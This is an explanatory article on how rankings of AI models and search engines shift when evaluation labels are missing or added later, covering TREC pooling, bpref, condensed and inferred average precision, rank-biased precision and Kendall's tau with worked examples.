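# Stability of AI model rankings when evaluation labels are incomplete or added later

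## Partly labelled evaluation sets and how the stability of a ranking is measured

An evaluation of AI models gives several models the same tasks, scores their output and ranks them by score. The scores depend on verdicts by a person or a program about whether an answer is correct, a document is relevant to a search, or a reply is harmful. Verdicts take time and money, and many organisers publish a ranking while some are still missing. The ranking can change when more verdicts are added later, for example because the organisers find money for another round of review, a new model's answers need to be judged, or a user reports that the benchmark marks a correct answer as wrong. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, faced this problem decades before large language models (LLMs) existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

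An *item* is one unit of the test, such as a question, a coding problem or a search query. An *output* is what one model produces for one item. A *label* is a verdict on an output or on a possible answer, such as correct, relevant or harmful. People assign labels, and so do *model graders*, which are AI models that label other models' outputs (much of the literature calls them LLM judges). An evaluation set is *partly labelled* when some outputs, or some correct answers, have no label.

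### Labels on items and labels on outputs

A multiple-choice exam needs one label per item, the letter of the right answer. A program can then use this answer key to grade any model, including models built later. Free-form replies have no such key, so somebody has to read and label every output. Ten models on 100 items therefore need 1,000 labels, and an eleventh model adds 100 unlabelled outputs.

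Search evaluation falls in between. Each label applies to a document and a query, so it can be used to evaluate any search engine, but there are too many pairs to label them all. Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* that MS MARCO, a widely used search benchmark, has about a million queries and 8.8 million passages, which makes some 8.8 trillion pairs. Organisers therefore label a selection, often by pooling, which means labelling only the combined top results of several systems.

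### What can be missing

Missing labels do the least harm when the same items are unlabelled for every model. If reviewers read every model's answers to the same 500 of 5,000 prompts, the comparison is noisier than it would be with all 5,000, and a different model may do better on the unread prompts. But all the models are scored on the same 500 prompts, so none has an easier test.

Problems arise when some models' outputs have labels and other models' outputs for the same items do not. This can happen because a model was added after the others were labelled, or because a grader failed. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study of model graders, reports that 9.7% of about 193,000 outputs received no label because the grader failed, and that smaller graders failed more often than larger ones. Sometimes a model has no scores on a whole task. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More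 Robust NLP System Evaluation*, list the usual reasons, including the cost of running large benchmarks, private datasets and errors in data collection.

An answer key can also lack correct answers. This gap is the hardest to see, because a correct answer outside the key looks like an ordinary mistake in the scores when it should be recorded as unjudged. Search evaluation traditionally assumed that every document had been judged for every query. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, pointed out that the standard measures treat documents no judge saw the same as documents a judge rejected. They proposed bpref, a measure that uses only judged documents.

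### Adding labels, and replacing them

New labels can fill in missing labels or replace existing ones, and only replacement is *relabelling*. An experiment on recommender systems in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) does both. The relabelling arm ignores the human labels and has a model grader judge every user-product pair in the pool. The other arm keeps the human labels and has the grader judge only the unlabelled pairs, which would otherwise count as not relevant.

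An analyst can work out in advance how far added labels could move a score, as the example below shows, but relabelling has no such limit because any existing verdict may change.

Added labels can also change a system's score indirectly, by increasing the number of known relevant documents. Recall is the share of those documents that a system found. Suppose system X finds the only known relevant document for query 1 and neither of the two for query 2, while system Y finds none for query 1 and one of the two for query 2. Average recall is 50% for X and 25% for Y. If other systems then find three more relevant documents for query 1, which X and Y both missed, X drops to 12.5% and Y leads, although the labels on the documents X and Y returned have not changed. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) looked for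 such reversals by adding 11 search systems to a pool in 500 random orders on each of four datasets, keeping earlier labels fixed. They found some on two of the datasets, always between systems whose final scores differed by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Missing at random

Labels are *missing at random* when whether an output gets a label depends neither on its quality nor on which model produced it. Choosing which outputs to label by a lottery over all of them satisfies this condition. Statisticians often use a weaker one. For example, *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) ranks models from people's choices between two replies. It allows the chance of a label to vary with the prompt and the pair of models, as long as, for a given prompt and pair, that chance does not depend on which reply would have won. Labelled data alone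 cannot confirm either condition, because checking it would require the missing labels.

There are good reasons to doubt it in practice. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) say that human reviewers concentrate on fluent or high-impact outputs and often leave weaker ones unread. Bad outputs are then underrepresented among the labels. Counting every unread output as bad overcorrects, because some are good, and Zhang and colleagues warn of severe bias from doing so.

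Rassin and colleagues showed that how labels are selected can change a ranking even when the number of labels stays fixed. They built a search dataset with nearly all relevant passages labelled, then kept only one relevant passage per query and ranked 12 search systems again. When they picked that passage at random, 3.2% of the pairs of systems were in the wrong order on average. When they instead picked the first relevant passage returned by one of the search systems, which is closer to how annotators find passages, 19.2% were in the wrong order.

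### An example with 100 questions

Two models answer the same 100 questions. Reviewers have labelled 60 of model A's outputs correct and 30 wrong, with 10 still unlabelled. They have labelled 55 of model B's outputs correct and 15 wrong, with 30 unlabelled.

| How the unlabelled outputs are treated | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 60% | 55% | A |
| Dropped | 66.7% | 78.6% | B |
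| Lowest and highest possible score | 60 to 70% | 55 to 85% | open |
| Later labels find 5 of A's 10 and 15 of B's 30 correct | 65% | 70% | B |
| Later labels find 5 of A's 10 and 6 of B's 30 correct | 65% | 61% | A |

The first two rows use the same data but give different winners. Counting blanks as wrong assumes that none of B's 30 unlabelled outputs is correct. Dropping them assumes that they are as good as the 70 labelled ones, so that between 23 and 24 of them are correct. That estimate is far too high if reviewers chose B's fluent answers first.

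The bounds in the third row need no guess, but they don't settle the order either. B overtakes A if B gains at least six more correct answers from its blanks than A gains from its own. B has 30 blanks and A has 10, so either outcome is plausible. If B had the same 55 correct answers but fewer than five blanks, A would stay ahead whatever the later labels were. This arithmetic is worth doing before interpreting a ranking. An analyst who wants a narrower answer must either label more outputs or use prediction-powered inference, which fills the blanks with a model grader's labels and corrects the grader's average using its errors on a human-labelled random sample.

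### Why models should share their labelled items

A second problem with dropping the blanks is that the models are scored on different sets of questions, which may not be equally hard. A's 66.7% comes from 90 questions and B's 78.6% from 70. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students who took an exam in different years, where the one with the higher mark may have had the easier exam. Deployed systems can create this mismatch unintentionally. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a router, a program that decides which model answers which prompt. If it sends the harder prompts to the larger model, the larger model looks worse than it is.

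Shared items also reduce the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. With separate items, the standard error of the difference between two scores is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

and with shared items it is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores item by item. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so r is usually positive and the last term takes something off.

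If two models score 70% and 72% on separate sets of 200 items, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. If they instead answer the same 200 items and differ on 10% of them, with the better model alone right on 12 and the other alone right on 8, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. A two-point lead is still within the noise, but it would reach the usual 95% standard with around 960 shared items, compared with nearly 4,000 per model if the items were separate. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, are similar. For models that solve about half of the problems, a difference has to reach 11 points with the formula for separate items and 8 points with the one for shared items, or 2 to 4 points if each model also answers every problem many times and the analyst averages the results.

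In the example with 100 questions, A and B share between 60 and 70 labelled questions. Comparing them only on the shared questions is fair for that set, but it discards up to 40 questions. It also does not correct a biased choice of what to label. If reviewers skipped the questions that B answered badly, those questions are missing from the shared set too.

When a model has no scores on a task, Himmi and colleagues object both to discarding the data and to ignoring the task, since either can bias the ranking. They instead keep the partial order and average over every complete order that agrees with it. If a task shows model 1 ahead of model 2, and model 3 was never run on it, then model 3 could be first, second or third. It beats model 1 in one of those three orders and model 2 in two, so it gets a credit of one third against model 1 and two thirds against model 2. Adding these credits over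 all tasks gives the final ranking. The method treats each complete order as equally likely, which is again an assumption about the missing scores. As a result, a strong model that was not run on a task gets the same credit there as an average one.

### Kendall's τ

To say how far a whole ranking has moved, most studies use Kendall's τ, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. Take every possible pair of models. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. For n models without ties,

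τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. The share of reversed pairs, (1 − τ)/2, is easier to picture. Five models make ten pairs. If two neighbours in the ranking swap places, nine pairs keep their order (C = 9) and one is reversed (D = 1), so τ is 0.8 and 10% of the pairs are reversed.

Buckley and Voorhees report a convention from earlier work that treats two rankings as equivalent when τ is above 0.9 and as noticeably different when it is below 0.8. The 0.9 threshold comes from research on disagreement between human judges. According to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), Voorhees found in a 2000 study that label sets from different judges gave rankings with τ between 0.841 and 0.996, averaging 0.938, and concluded that values above 0.9 were reliable. Other comparisons of human labels give similar values.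 For the question-answering track of TREC, the long-running US series of retrieval evaluations, *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* cites an average τ of 0.956 between rankings from a single judge and rankings from three judges whose disagreements the organisers had settled.

The 0.9 threshold reflects how much a ranking moves when one competent person does the labelling instead of another. It does not measure how much movement a buyer or a regulator can tolerate, and it is hard to apply across leaderboards of different sizes. With five models, reversing one pair lowers τ to 0.8, so only an identical order counts as equivalent. One of the collections that Buckley and Voorhees used had 124 systems, which form 7,626 pairs, and about 380 of those can be reversed before τ drops to 0.9. τ also depends on the scoring rule. In the EIREX evaluation, 5,000 random pairs of label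 sets gave an average τ of 0.927 for average precision over the top 100 results, but only 0.739 for a measure based solely on the position of the first relevant result.

τ gives every pair of models the same weight. Reversing first and second place lowers τ as much as reversing the two weakest models, and reversing two models with a wide score gap lowers it as much as reversing two that are a hundredth of a point apart. Including weak models raises τ, because any set of labels will put them at the bottom. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) shows this with 75 search systems, which a model grader and humans ranked with an agreement of τ = 0.89. Among the 60 strongest, which are presumably the systems readers care about, τ was 0.84, meaning that about 8% of pairs were reversed.

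Rassin and colleagues add that a real ranking contains statistical ties, which differ from ordinary ties because A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C. They propose counting the ordered pairs of systems for which the two rankings agree on whether the first is *significantly* better than the second. This measure penalizes mistaking a clear win for a tie less than reporting the loser as the winner. Their main conclusions also held under this measure, and they continue to use τ because it is simple.

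### Bootstrap swap probability

How much a reversal matters depends on how certain the original order was. The bootstrap estimates this by drawing new samples from the existing data. Nelson and colleagues start from a table with one row per query and one column per search system. They draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement, so some queries appear more than once and others not at all. They then average each column and rank the systems, and repeat the process 10,000 times. The *swap probability* of a pair is the fraction of draws in which its order is reversed, and they call the order uncertain if this exceeds 5%. The swap probability is about 16% for the two models that scored 70% and 72% on 200 shared items.

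Nelson and colleagues found 27 pairs that a model grader and the human labels ranked in opposite orders on their main measure. In 20 of these, the human labels themselves left the order uncertain. There were too few queries to establish from the human labels that the grader was wrong about those 20 pairs, but it may still have been wrong.

Resampling items, however, does not measure the uncertainty from missing labels, because each resample has the same gaps. If the example with A and B is scaled up to 10,000 questions in the same proportions and blanks are counted as wrong, A leads by 60% to 55% and the swap probability is practically zero. But A has 1,000 unlabelled outputs and B has 3,000. If half of each model's unlabelled outputs are correct, B wins by five points.

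## Search-engine evaluation with missing judgments, 1975 to 2009

The standard design for testing search engines dates from the 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon ran experiments at Cranfield in England. It uses a *test collection*, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries, and a list of judgments (the search researchers' word for labels) of which documents are relevant to each query. Cleverdon's collection held only 1,400 documents, few enough for people to judge every document against every query. The Cranfield assumption is that the judging is complete in this way. When this holds, any document a later search engine returns from the collection already has a judgment.

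Collections soon became too large for people to judge every document for every query. Buckley and Voorhees put the average TREC collection at about 800,000 documents and 50 queries, which makes 40 million query-document pairs. At 30 seconds a pair, judging them all would take more than 330,000 hours. The web was far larger, with over three billion pages accessible through Google by January 2004.

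### Pooling at TREC

Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen described pooling, a way round this, in a 1975 report to the British Library. TREC has used pooling since the 1990s, and *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) explains the procedure. TREC calls its queries *topics* because each one states what a searcher wants, with a short title.

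1. The organisers give every participating group the same documents and topics.
2. Each group submits one or more *runs*. A run is the output of one system, with a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for each topic.
3. For each topic, the organisers take the top *k* documents (typically 100) from a selection of the runs, merge them and remove duplicates. The result is the pool.
4. An assessor reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or not relevant.
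5. A program scores all the runs and counts every document outside the pool as not relevant.

In the TREC-8 data that Buckley and Voorhees used, 70 runs contributed up to 100 documents each per topic. A pool could have held up to 7,000 documents, but the runs overlapped so much that the average pool held about 2,500, less than 0.5% of the collection. The assessors found about 95 relevant documents per topic.

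Most of the scores in this section are versions of *average precision*. Precision at rank k, written P(k), is the share of the first k documents that are relevant. If a topic has R known relevant documents, then

AP = (1/R) · Σ P(k)

where the sum runs over the ranks at which the system returned a relevant document. Relevant documents that the system missed add nothing. The mean over all topics is called MAP.

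Pooling can miss relevant documents and still rank systems correctly if the missing judgments lower all systems' scores about equally. Systems that contributed to the pool are partly protected because an assessor has read their top documents. If a system did not contribute, any relevant document that it alone finds counts as irrelevant. Researchers call a collection *reusable* if it also scores such systems fairly.

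### Zobel's test of systems outside the pool

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, estimated how much a run's score loses when the run doesn't contribute to the pool. In his test, which later researchers named "leave out uniques", the analyst takes a run that contributed, deletes from the judgments the relevant documents that only that run added to the pool, and scores the run again. The new score is roughly what the run would have received if its builders had not taken part in TREC that year. The average change across all pooled runs gives an estimate for the whole collection.

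According to Buckley and colleagues, the average change in score that Zobel found was 0.5% for the TREC-5 collection and 2.2% for TREC-3. A system with an average precision of 0.300 would therefore drop to about 0.299 on TREC-5 and 0.293 on TREC-3. These drops are smaller than the difference needed to tell two runs apart in TREC-8. Buckley and Voorhees calculated that two runs there had to differ by 0.040 in mean average precision before an analyst could be 95% confident about which was better.

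Zobel concluded that the relative performance of systems appeared reliable, but that recall was overestimated because many relevant documents had probably never been found. Topics with many known relevant documents also had the most undiscovered ones. He also simulated shallower pools and found that quality fell substantially when each run contributed only its top 10 documents, but not when it contributed its top 50.

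TREC's organisers later used a stricter version of the test, which removes all relevant documents that only one group found. Runs from one group are often near copies of each other, so a document that two of them return is not unique to either run, even though it would have gone unjudged if the group had not taken part. The stricter test gave average changes of 0.8% for TREC-8 and 1.1% for the TREC-9 web collection. The changes were larger for two collections for searching across languages, at 6.3% and 8.0%, and Buckley and colleagues attribute such results to the small number of participants.

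The test cannot measure the effect of relevant documents that every group missed, because it only removes documents that somebody found. If all the groups use similar methods, no run has many unique documents, so the average change is small even when the whole pool lacks some kind of relevant document. A small average change is therefore good evidence only if the pooled systems differed from one another.

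### Buckley and Voorhees's experiment

Zobel had studied collections with deep pools. Buckley and Voorhees asked how a ranking changes when far more of the judgments are missing, as they would be in a much larger collection. They treated the existing judgments for three TREC collections as complete and excluded runs that returned far fewer documents than the others.

| | TREC-8 | TREC-10 | TREC-12 |
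|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 528,000, mostly news | 1.7 million web pages | 528,000, mostly news |
| Topics | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Runs | 124 | 77 | 73 |
| Groups | 38 | 26 | 16 |
| Relevant documents per topic | 94.6 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| MAP difference needed for 95% confidence, as a share of the best score | 9.7% | 16.6% | 7.7% |

For each topic they shuffled the relevant documents and, separately, the judged nonrelevant ones. They kept the first 90% of each list, then the first 80%, and so on down to 1%, which gave 17 sets of judgments per collection, including the full one. Every topic kept at least one relevant and ten nonrelevant documents. They then ranked all the runs with each set and calculated Kendall's τ between that ranking and the one from the full judgments.

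Three of the four measures they compared, MAP, *precision at 10* and *R-precision*, depend only on where the known relevant documents appear in the results. Precision at 10 is the share of relevant documents among the first ten. R-precision is the share among the first R, where R is the number of known relevant documents for the topic, so a topic with 40 of them is scored on the first 40 results.

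The fourth measure was their own *bpref*, short for binary preference, which depends on how often a system ranks a judged nonrelevant document above a relevant one. For a topic with R relevant documents,

bpref = (1/R) · Σ (1 − n/R)

The sum runs over the relevant documents that the system returned, and for each one, n is the number of judged nonrelevant documents ranked above it. Only the first R judged nonrelevant documents in the list count towards n, so no term falls below zero.

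Suppose a topic has two known relevant documents and a system returns this list:

relevant, nonrelevant, unjudged, relevant, nonrelevant

Under bpref, the first relevant document scores 1 because nothing is ranked above it. The second scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 because one judged nonrelevant document is ranked above it, so bpref is 0.75. Average precision is also 0.75, because precision is 1/1 at the first relevant document and 2/4 at the second. Adding another unjudged document directly above the second relevant one moves the relevant one from rank 4 to rank 5. Precision at that document falls to 2/5 and average precision falls to 0.70, while bpref stays at 0.75.

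Dividing by R makes bpref coarse when a topic has only one or two relevant documents, which happened often once Buckley and Voorhees had removed most of the judgments. They therefore used a variant, bpref-10, that counts the first 10 + R judged nonrelevant documents and divides by 10 + R. On the same five-document list it gives 0.96, since the penalty for one misplaced document is 1/12 instead of 1/2.

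With all judgments available, bpref-10 ranked the runs much as MAP did, with τ values of 0.934, 0.895 and 0.942 in TREC-8, TREC-10 and TREC-12. R-precision agreed with MAP somewhat less (0.851 to 0.916), and precision at 10 agreed least (0.721 to 0.813).

As the judgment sets shrank, average scores on the three older measures fell steadily, whereas bpref-10 scores rose slowly until the sets became very small. The order of the systems also changed. For bpref-10, τ stayed above 0.9 until half of the judgments remained in TREC-10, the noisiest collection, and until a quarter remained in TREC-8. Rankings by MAP and R-precision moved away from their original order sooner. For precision at 10, τ dropped early and then levelled off. In TREC-10, precision at 10 was slightly more stable than bpref-10 once 40% or less of the judgments remained, which Buckley and Voorhees attribute to its having already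 lost most of its information.

These percentages do not carry over directly to other evaluation sets, because a topic in TREC-10 still had about 34 known relevant documents after losing half of them, and a topic in TREC-8 had about 24 after losing three quarters. At the 5% level, between 26% and 40% of topics had a single relevant document left, and at the 1% level between 78% and 92% did. Buckley and Voorhees warn that the results at the low end mostly reflect these small counts, since every measure is unstable with so few relevant documents. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of judging a small share of a collection from the effect of having few judgments in total.

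They also tested the opposite problem, where a collection contains judgments on documents that no longer exist, as can happen when web pages disappear. They kept all the judgments and randomly deleted up to half of the documents. This did not strongly affect any of the four measures, and τ generally fell below 0.9 only when half of the documents were gone.

The main limit of the experiment is that Buckley and Voorhees deleted judgments at random, so every run lost them at the same rate, whatever kind of documents it returned. With pooling, the gaps depend on the system. A run in the pool has judgments for all its top documents, while a run that didn't contribute may have very few. Buckley and Voorhees knew this and stated that bpref would be valid if, for a given system and rank, a relevant document were as likely to be in the pool as a nonrelevant one. They thought this condition was reasonable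 for systems that resemble the pooled ones, but warned that a good system built on a new idea could violate it. The only supporting evidence they could offer was that MAP and bpref agreed closely over all 124 TREC-8 runs, 54 of which had not contributed to the pool.

### Evidence of bias in the pools

In 2007, two groups looked at gaps in the judgments that depend on the system being evaluated. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues start from the premise that pooling is inherently biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool, and propose a correction, discussed below. Buckley and colleagues found a run that showed how large the bias could be.

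The run came from a 2005 TREC collection named AQUAINT, made up of about a million news articles. The organisers chose its 50 topics from earlier years' topics on which systems had done badly. Fifty runs each contributed their top 55 documents to the pool. Many of these runs involved human help or unusual methods, so the organisers expected the pool to be good. One run, from Chris Buckley's company Sabir Research, built each query from the 250 terms that occurred most often in documents that assessors had marked relevant to the same topic in an older collection, without relying on the topic's wording.

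On AQUAINT the run had a MAP of 0.266, slightly above the median of the pooled runs. But about 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pools were relevant documents that no other run had contributed, the highest proportion for any run in the main TREC collections up to then. Without those documents its MAP would have been 0.202, or 24% lower. The next-largest loss was 12%, for the best run in the pool, and all the others lost 8% or less. If Sabir had not taken part in 2005 but had later tested the same software on the finished collection, it would have got the lower score and could not have known that it was too low.

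Buckley and colleagues traced the difference to the words in the topic titles. For each word in a topic's title, they calculated the share of the topic's relevant documents that contain it, then averaged these shares over the title. The average was 0.719 in AQUAINT and 0.588 in the older collection for the same 50 topics, and it was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of them. For the relevant documents that only Sabir found, the average was 0.530.

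Their explanation is that search engines sensibly rank documents containing words from the topic title first, and a larger collection has more such documents. If the pool stays the same size, these documents crowd out relevant ones that use other words. At rank 55, where the AQUAINT pool stopped, the runs were still returning mostly title-word documents, and many documents just below that rank were probably relevant too. In the older collection, both the share of title words and the chance of finding a relevant document had already dropped by that rank. Zobel's finding that a depth of 50 was enough therefore held only for collections of the size he studied.

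| Collection | Documents | Share of pool judged relevant | Average change when unique documents are left out | Title-word share of relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 news | 528,155 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.688 |
| TREC-8 small web | 250,000 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 0.850 |
| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 17.4% | 3.2% | 0.719 |
| Terabyte 2004 | 25 million | 18.3% | 9.6% | 0.889 |
| Terabyte 2005 | 25 million | 23.0% | 3.9% | 0.898 |

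The title-word share also depends on the type of document and the topics, so a high share does not by itself prove bias. The small web collection has a share of 0.850. To look for relevant documents that its pool had missed, Buckley and colleagues built a run with Sabir's method and had an assessor judge the first 15 unjudged documents for each topic. The assessor found less than one new relevant document per topic on average.

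The terabyte collections worried Buckley and colleagues more. These contain 25 million web pages, and title words were still common at rank 1,000, far below the pool depths of 85 and 100. Yet the usual checks had shown little cause for concern, especially in 2005, when the average change was 3.9%. MAP and bpref ranked the systems almost identically in both years. Buckley and colleagues think the checks failed because nearly all the runs began with a search for the title words and so shared the bias in the judgments. They admit that their evidence for these two collections is circumstantial, because no submitted run exposed the gap as Sabir's had for AQUAINT. The case still weakens the 2004 defence of bpref, since two measures can agree on every system tested and both be unfair to a different kind of system.

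How much this matters depends on which systems a researcher compares. Buckley and colleagues see no evidence that the rankings of the pooled systems were unfair. An unpooled system may score too low against a pooled one, so a win can be trusted, but a loss may be due to the missing judgments. They know of no upper limit on the error when two unpooled systems are compared. A new method can therefore look like a failure on a biased collection even though more judgments would have shown an improvement.

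A larger pool would help, but for 25 million pages it would have to be deeper than TREC could judge. Buckley and colleagues considered *move-to-front pooling*, which Cormack and others had proposed in 1998. Every system starts with the same priority, and the assessor always judges the next document from the system with the highest priority. A relevant document moves that system to the front, and a nonrelevant one lowers its priority. With as many judgments as a pool of depth 50 would need, this method would have found 79% of the relevant documents in the official pool while covering only 48% of the nonrelevant ones. An organiser could then go down to about rank 200 with the judging effort normally needed for rank 100, but that is still too shallow for the largest collections.

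Another option is to judge a random sample from deep in the rankings. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2007) describes how TREC's terabyte track judged both a normal pool and a deep random sample in 2006 to measure the effects of sparse and biased judgments. The systems ranked somewhat differently under the two sets of judgments.

### Removing unjudged documents from the list

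Other researchers changed the scoring instead of the pool. Tetsuya Sakai proposed the simplest method, the *condensed list*, in 2007. The analyst deletes every unjudged document from a system's results, moves the remaining documents up, and applies an ordinary measure such as average precision. Suppose one document in a five-document list is unjudged, and deleting it leaves relevant, nonrelevant, relevant, nonrelevant. Precision is 1/1 at the first relevant document and 2/3 at the second, so condensed average precision is 0.83.

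Condensed average precision and bpref use the same information and differ in one denominator. If a relevant document is at rank k in the condensed list, with n judged nonrelevant documents above it, it contributes

1 − n/k

to condensed average precision and

1 − n/R

to bpref, with the same limit on n as before. For a topic with 50 relevant documents, suppose that the first result is nonrelevant and the second is relevant. Condensed average precision takes away half of the credit for the second document, and bpref takes away a fiftieth. Errors at the top of the list, which users notice most, thus cost very little under bpref when a topic has many relevant documents.

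In tests that repeated Buckley and Voorhees's random removal of judgments on four collections, condensed measures kept system rankings more stable than average precision did, and they generally matched or beat bpref. They also detected a larger number of significant differences between systems when only 10% of the judgments remained. Bpref was sometimes unreliable at that level. On one collection, 10 of the 39 significant differences it found disappeared when all the judgments were used.

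Deleting unjudged documents, like dropping blank answers, assumes that they are about as good as the judged ones. This is reasonable if the judged documents were chosen at random, but not if they were chosen by pooling. Suppose a system that did not contribute to the pool returns a relevant document, then four unjudged ones, then the only other known relevant document. Its condensed average precision, computed after deleting the unjudged documents, is 1.0. If an assessor later judges all four irrelevant, the correct score is 0.67. The system's judged documents are the ones that other systems also ranked near the top, so they are probably better than the rest of its list, and the condensed score will tend to be too high.

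Later tests used shallower pools and pools with fewer contributing systems, which leave gaps closer to those in practice. In these tests, condensed measures were no longer consistently better than the ordinary versions, although condensed average precision still generally beat bpref. High stability when judgments are removed at random is weak evidence that a measure is good, because an alphabetical list of systems would stay the same however many judgments were missing.

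### Estimating average precision from a random sample

In *Inferred AP*, Yilmaz and Aslam treat average precision as the average result of a random experiment repeated many times. In each trial, a relevant document is chosen at random, and then a random rank is chosen from the top of the list down to that document. The result is 1 if the document at that rank is relevant and 0 if it is not. An analyst who has judged only a random sample of the pool can estimate the average of these results.

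Take a relevant document at rank k. With probability 1/k the second draw picks that document itself, which is known to be relevant. Otherwise it picks one of the documents above. Some of these belong to the pool, and the sample gives an estimate of how many of them are relevant. The others lie outside the pool, and the method counts them as nonrelevant. If d of the documents above rank k belong to the pool, and the sample includes a relevant and b nonrelevant documents from among them, then

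expected precision at rank k = 1/k + (d/k) · a/(a + b)

Yilmaz and Aslam add a small constant to a and b so that the fraction is defined even when the sample includes nothing above rank k. They average the result over the relevant documents in the sample, counting zero for any that the system did not return. When the judgments are complete, this average equals ordinary average precision apart from the effect of the small constant.

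If the unjudged document in the five-document list is in the pool but not in the sample, the relevant document at rank 4 has an expected precision of 1/4 + (3/4) · (1/2) = 0.625. Inferred average precision is then (1 + 0.625)/2, or 0.81. If the unjudged document is outside the pool, d falls from 3 to 2, the expected precision at rank 4 is 0.5, and inferred average precision returns to 0.75. The method therefore requires a record of all documents in the pool, including unjudged ones.

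Yilmaz and Aslam compared inferred average precision and bpref-10 on TREC-8 with the MAP from all the judgments. The error below is the typical distance (root mean square) from that MAP, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of judgments kept | Inferred AP: τ | bpref-10: τ | Inferred AP: error | bpref-10: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.920 | 0.899 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.027 | 0.148 |
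| 5% | 0.843 | 0.807 | 0.046 | 0.197 |

The bpref values are lower than those in the 2004 experiment partly because Buckley and Voorhees compared bpref with its own scores on all the judgments, whereas Yilmaz and Aslam compared it with MAP. Inferred average precision ranked systems slightly better than bpref, reversing about 5.8% of the pairs of systems at 10% of the judgments, compared with about 6.2% for bpref. Its larger advantage is that its scores stay close to the true MAP, so a reader can compare them with published results.

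Inferred average precision assumes that the sample is random and that the pool contains all the relevant documents. Selecting pooled documents at random can guarantee the first assumption. The second failed for AQUAINT, and a random sample of a biased pool has the same bias. A system that did not contribute to the pool and returns relevant documents from outside it loses score under inferred average precision, just as it does under MAP.

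### Bounding the score with rank-biased precision

Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel, who had run the 1998 test, took a different approach in 2008 with *rank-biased precision* (RBP). It allows the analyst to report how much of a score depends on unjudged documents. The measure describes a user who reads the first result and then, after each document, goes on to the next with a fixed probability p. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, give the formula as

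RBP = (1 − p) · Σ g(i) · p^(i−1)

where i is the rank, and g(i) is 1 if the document at that rank is relevant and 0 if it is not. The weights of all possible ranks add up to 1. Counting every unjudged document as nonrelevant gives the lowest possible score, and counting every one as relevant gives the highest. The distance between them is the total weight of the unjudged ranks. If the list stops at rank n, everything below it has a combined weight of p^n.

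With p = 0.5, the five-document list scores at least 0.5 · (1 + 0.125) = 0.56. The unjudged document at rank 3 could add 0.125 and everything below rank 5 could add 0.03, so the highest possible score is 0.72. With p = 0.8, which describes a more patient user, the range is 0.30 to 0.76. Two systems whose ranges do not overlap will keep their order as judgments are added.

Average precision has no comparably useful bound, because it depends on R, the number of relevant documents in the whole collection. The list above has an average precision of 0.75 if the topic has two relevant documents. If assessors later found 98 more that the system had missed, the score would fall to 0.015. Lu and colleagues call such measures recall-based and contrast them with utility-based measures like RBP, which depend only on what the user sees.

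Like the bounds in the example with 100 questions, these ranges require no guess about the missing labels but are often wide. For a pooled run judged down to rank 55 with p = 0.95, the documents below that rank can change the score by at most 0.06. For a run from outside the pool with p = 0.8, one unjudged document at the top adds 0.20 to the range. The ranges are therefore widest for systems outside the pool, which researchers most need to know about. A lower p reduces the uncertainty from deep ranks but bases the score on a handful of documents. In the tests with randomly removed judgments, low values of p separated fewer systems.

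RBP also has a drawback unrelated to missing labels. With p set to 0.95, a perfect list scores 0.40 on a topic with 10 relevant documents and 0.99 on one with 100, so topics with many relevant documents can have more influence on the average. If an analyst reports only the lower bound, as happens when a leaderboard allows only one number per system, unjudged documents again count as nonrelevant.

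### Predicting the missing judgments

Buttcher and colleagues proposed to fill the gaps automatically. The existing judgments serve as training examples for a classifier, a program that learns from labelled documents to sort new ones. For each topic, the classifier estimates from a document's content whether it is relevant, and the predicted judgments join the human ones. In the simplest form,

label of document x = 1 if the estimated probability that x is relevant exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

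The analyst then has a judgment for every document that any system returns, including systems built later, and can use ordinary measures. Buttcher and colleagues report that this method evaluated systems more accurately than alternatives such as bpref. The advantage was greatest when the human judgments were numerous but highly biased against some systems, as happens when a system that did not contribute to a deep pool is evaluated with that pool's judgments.

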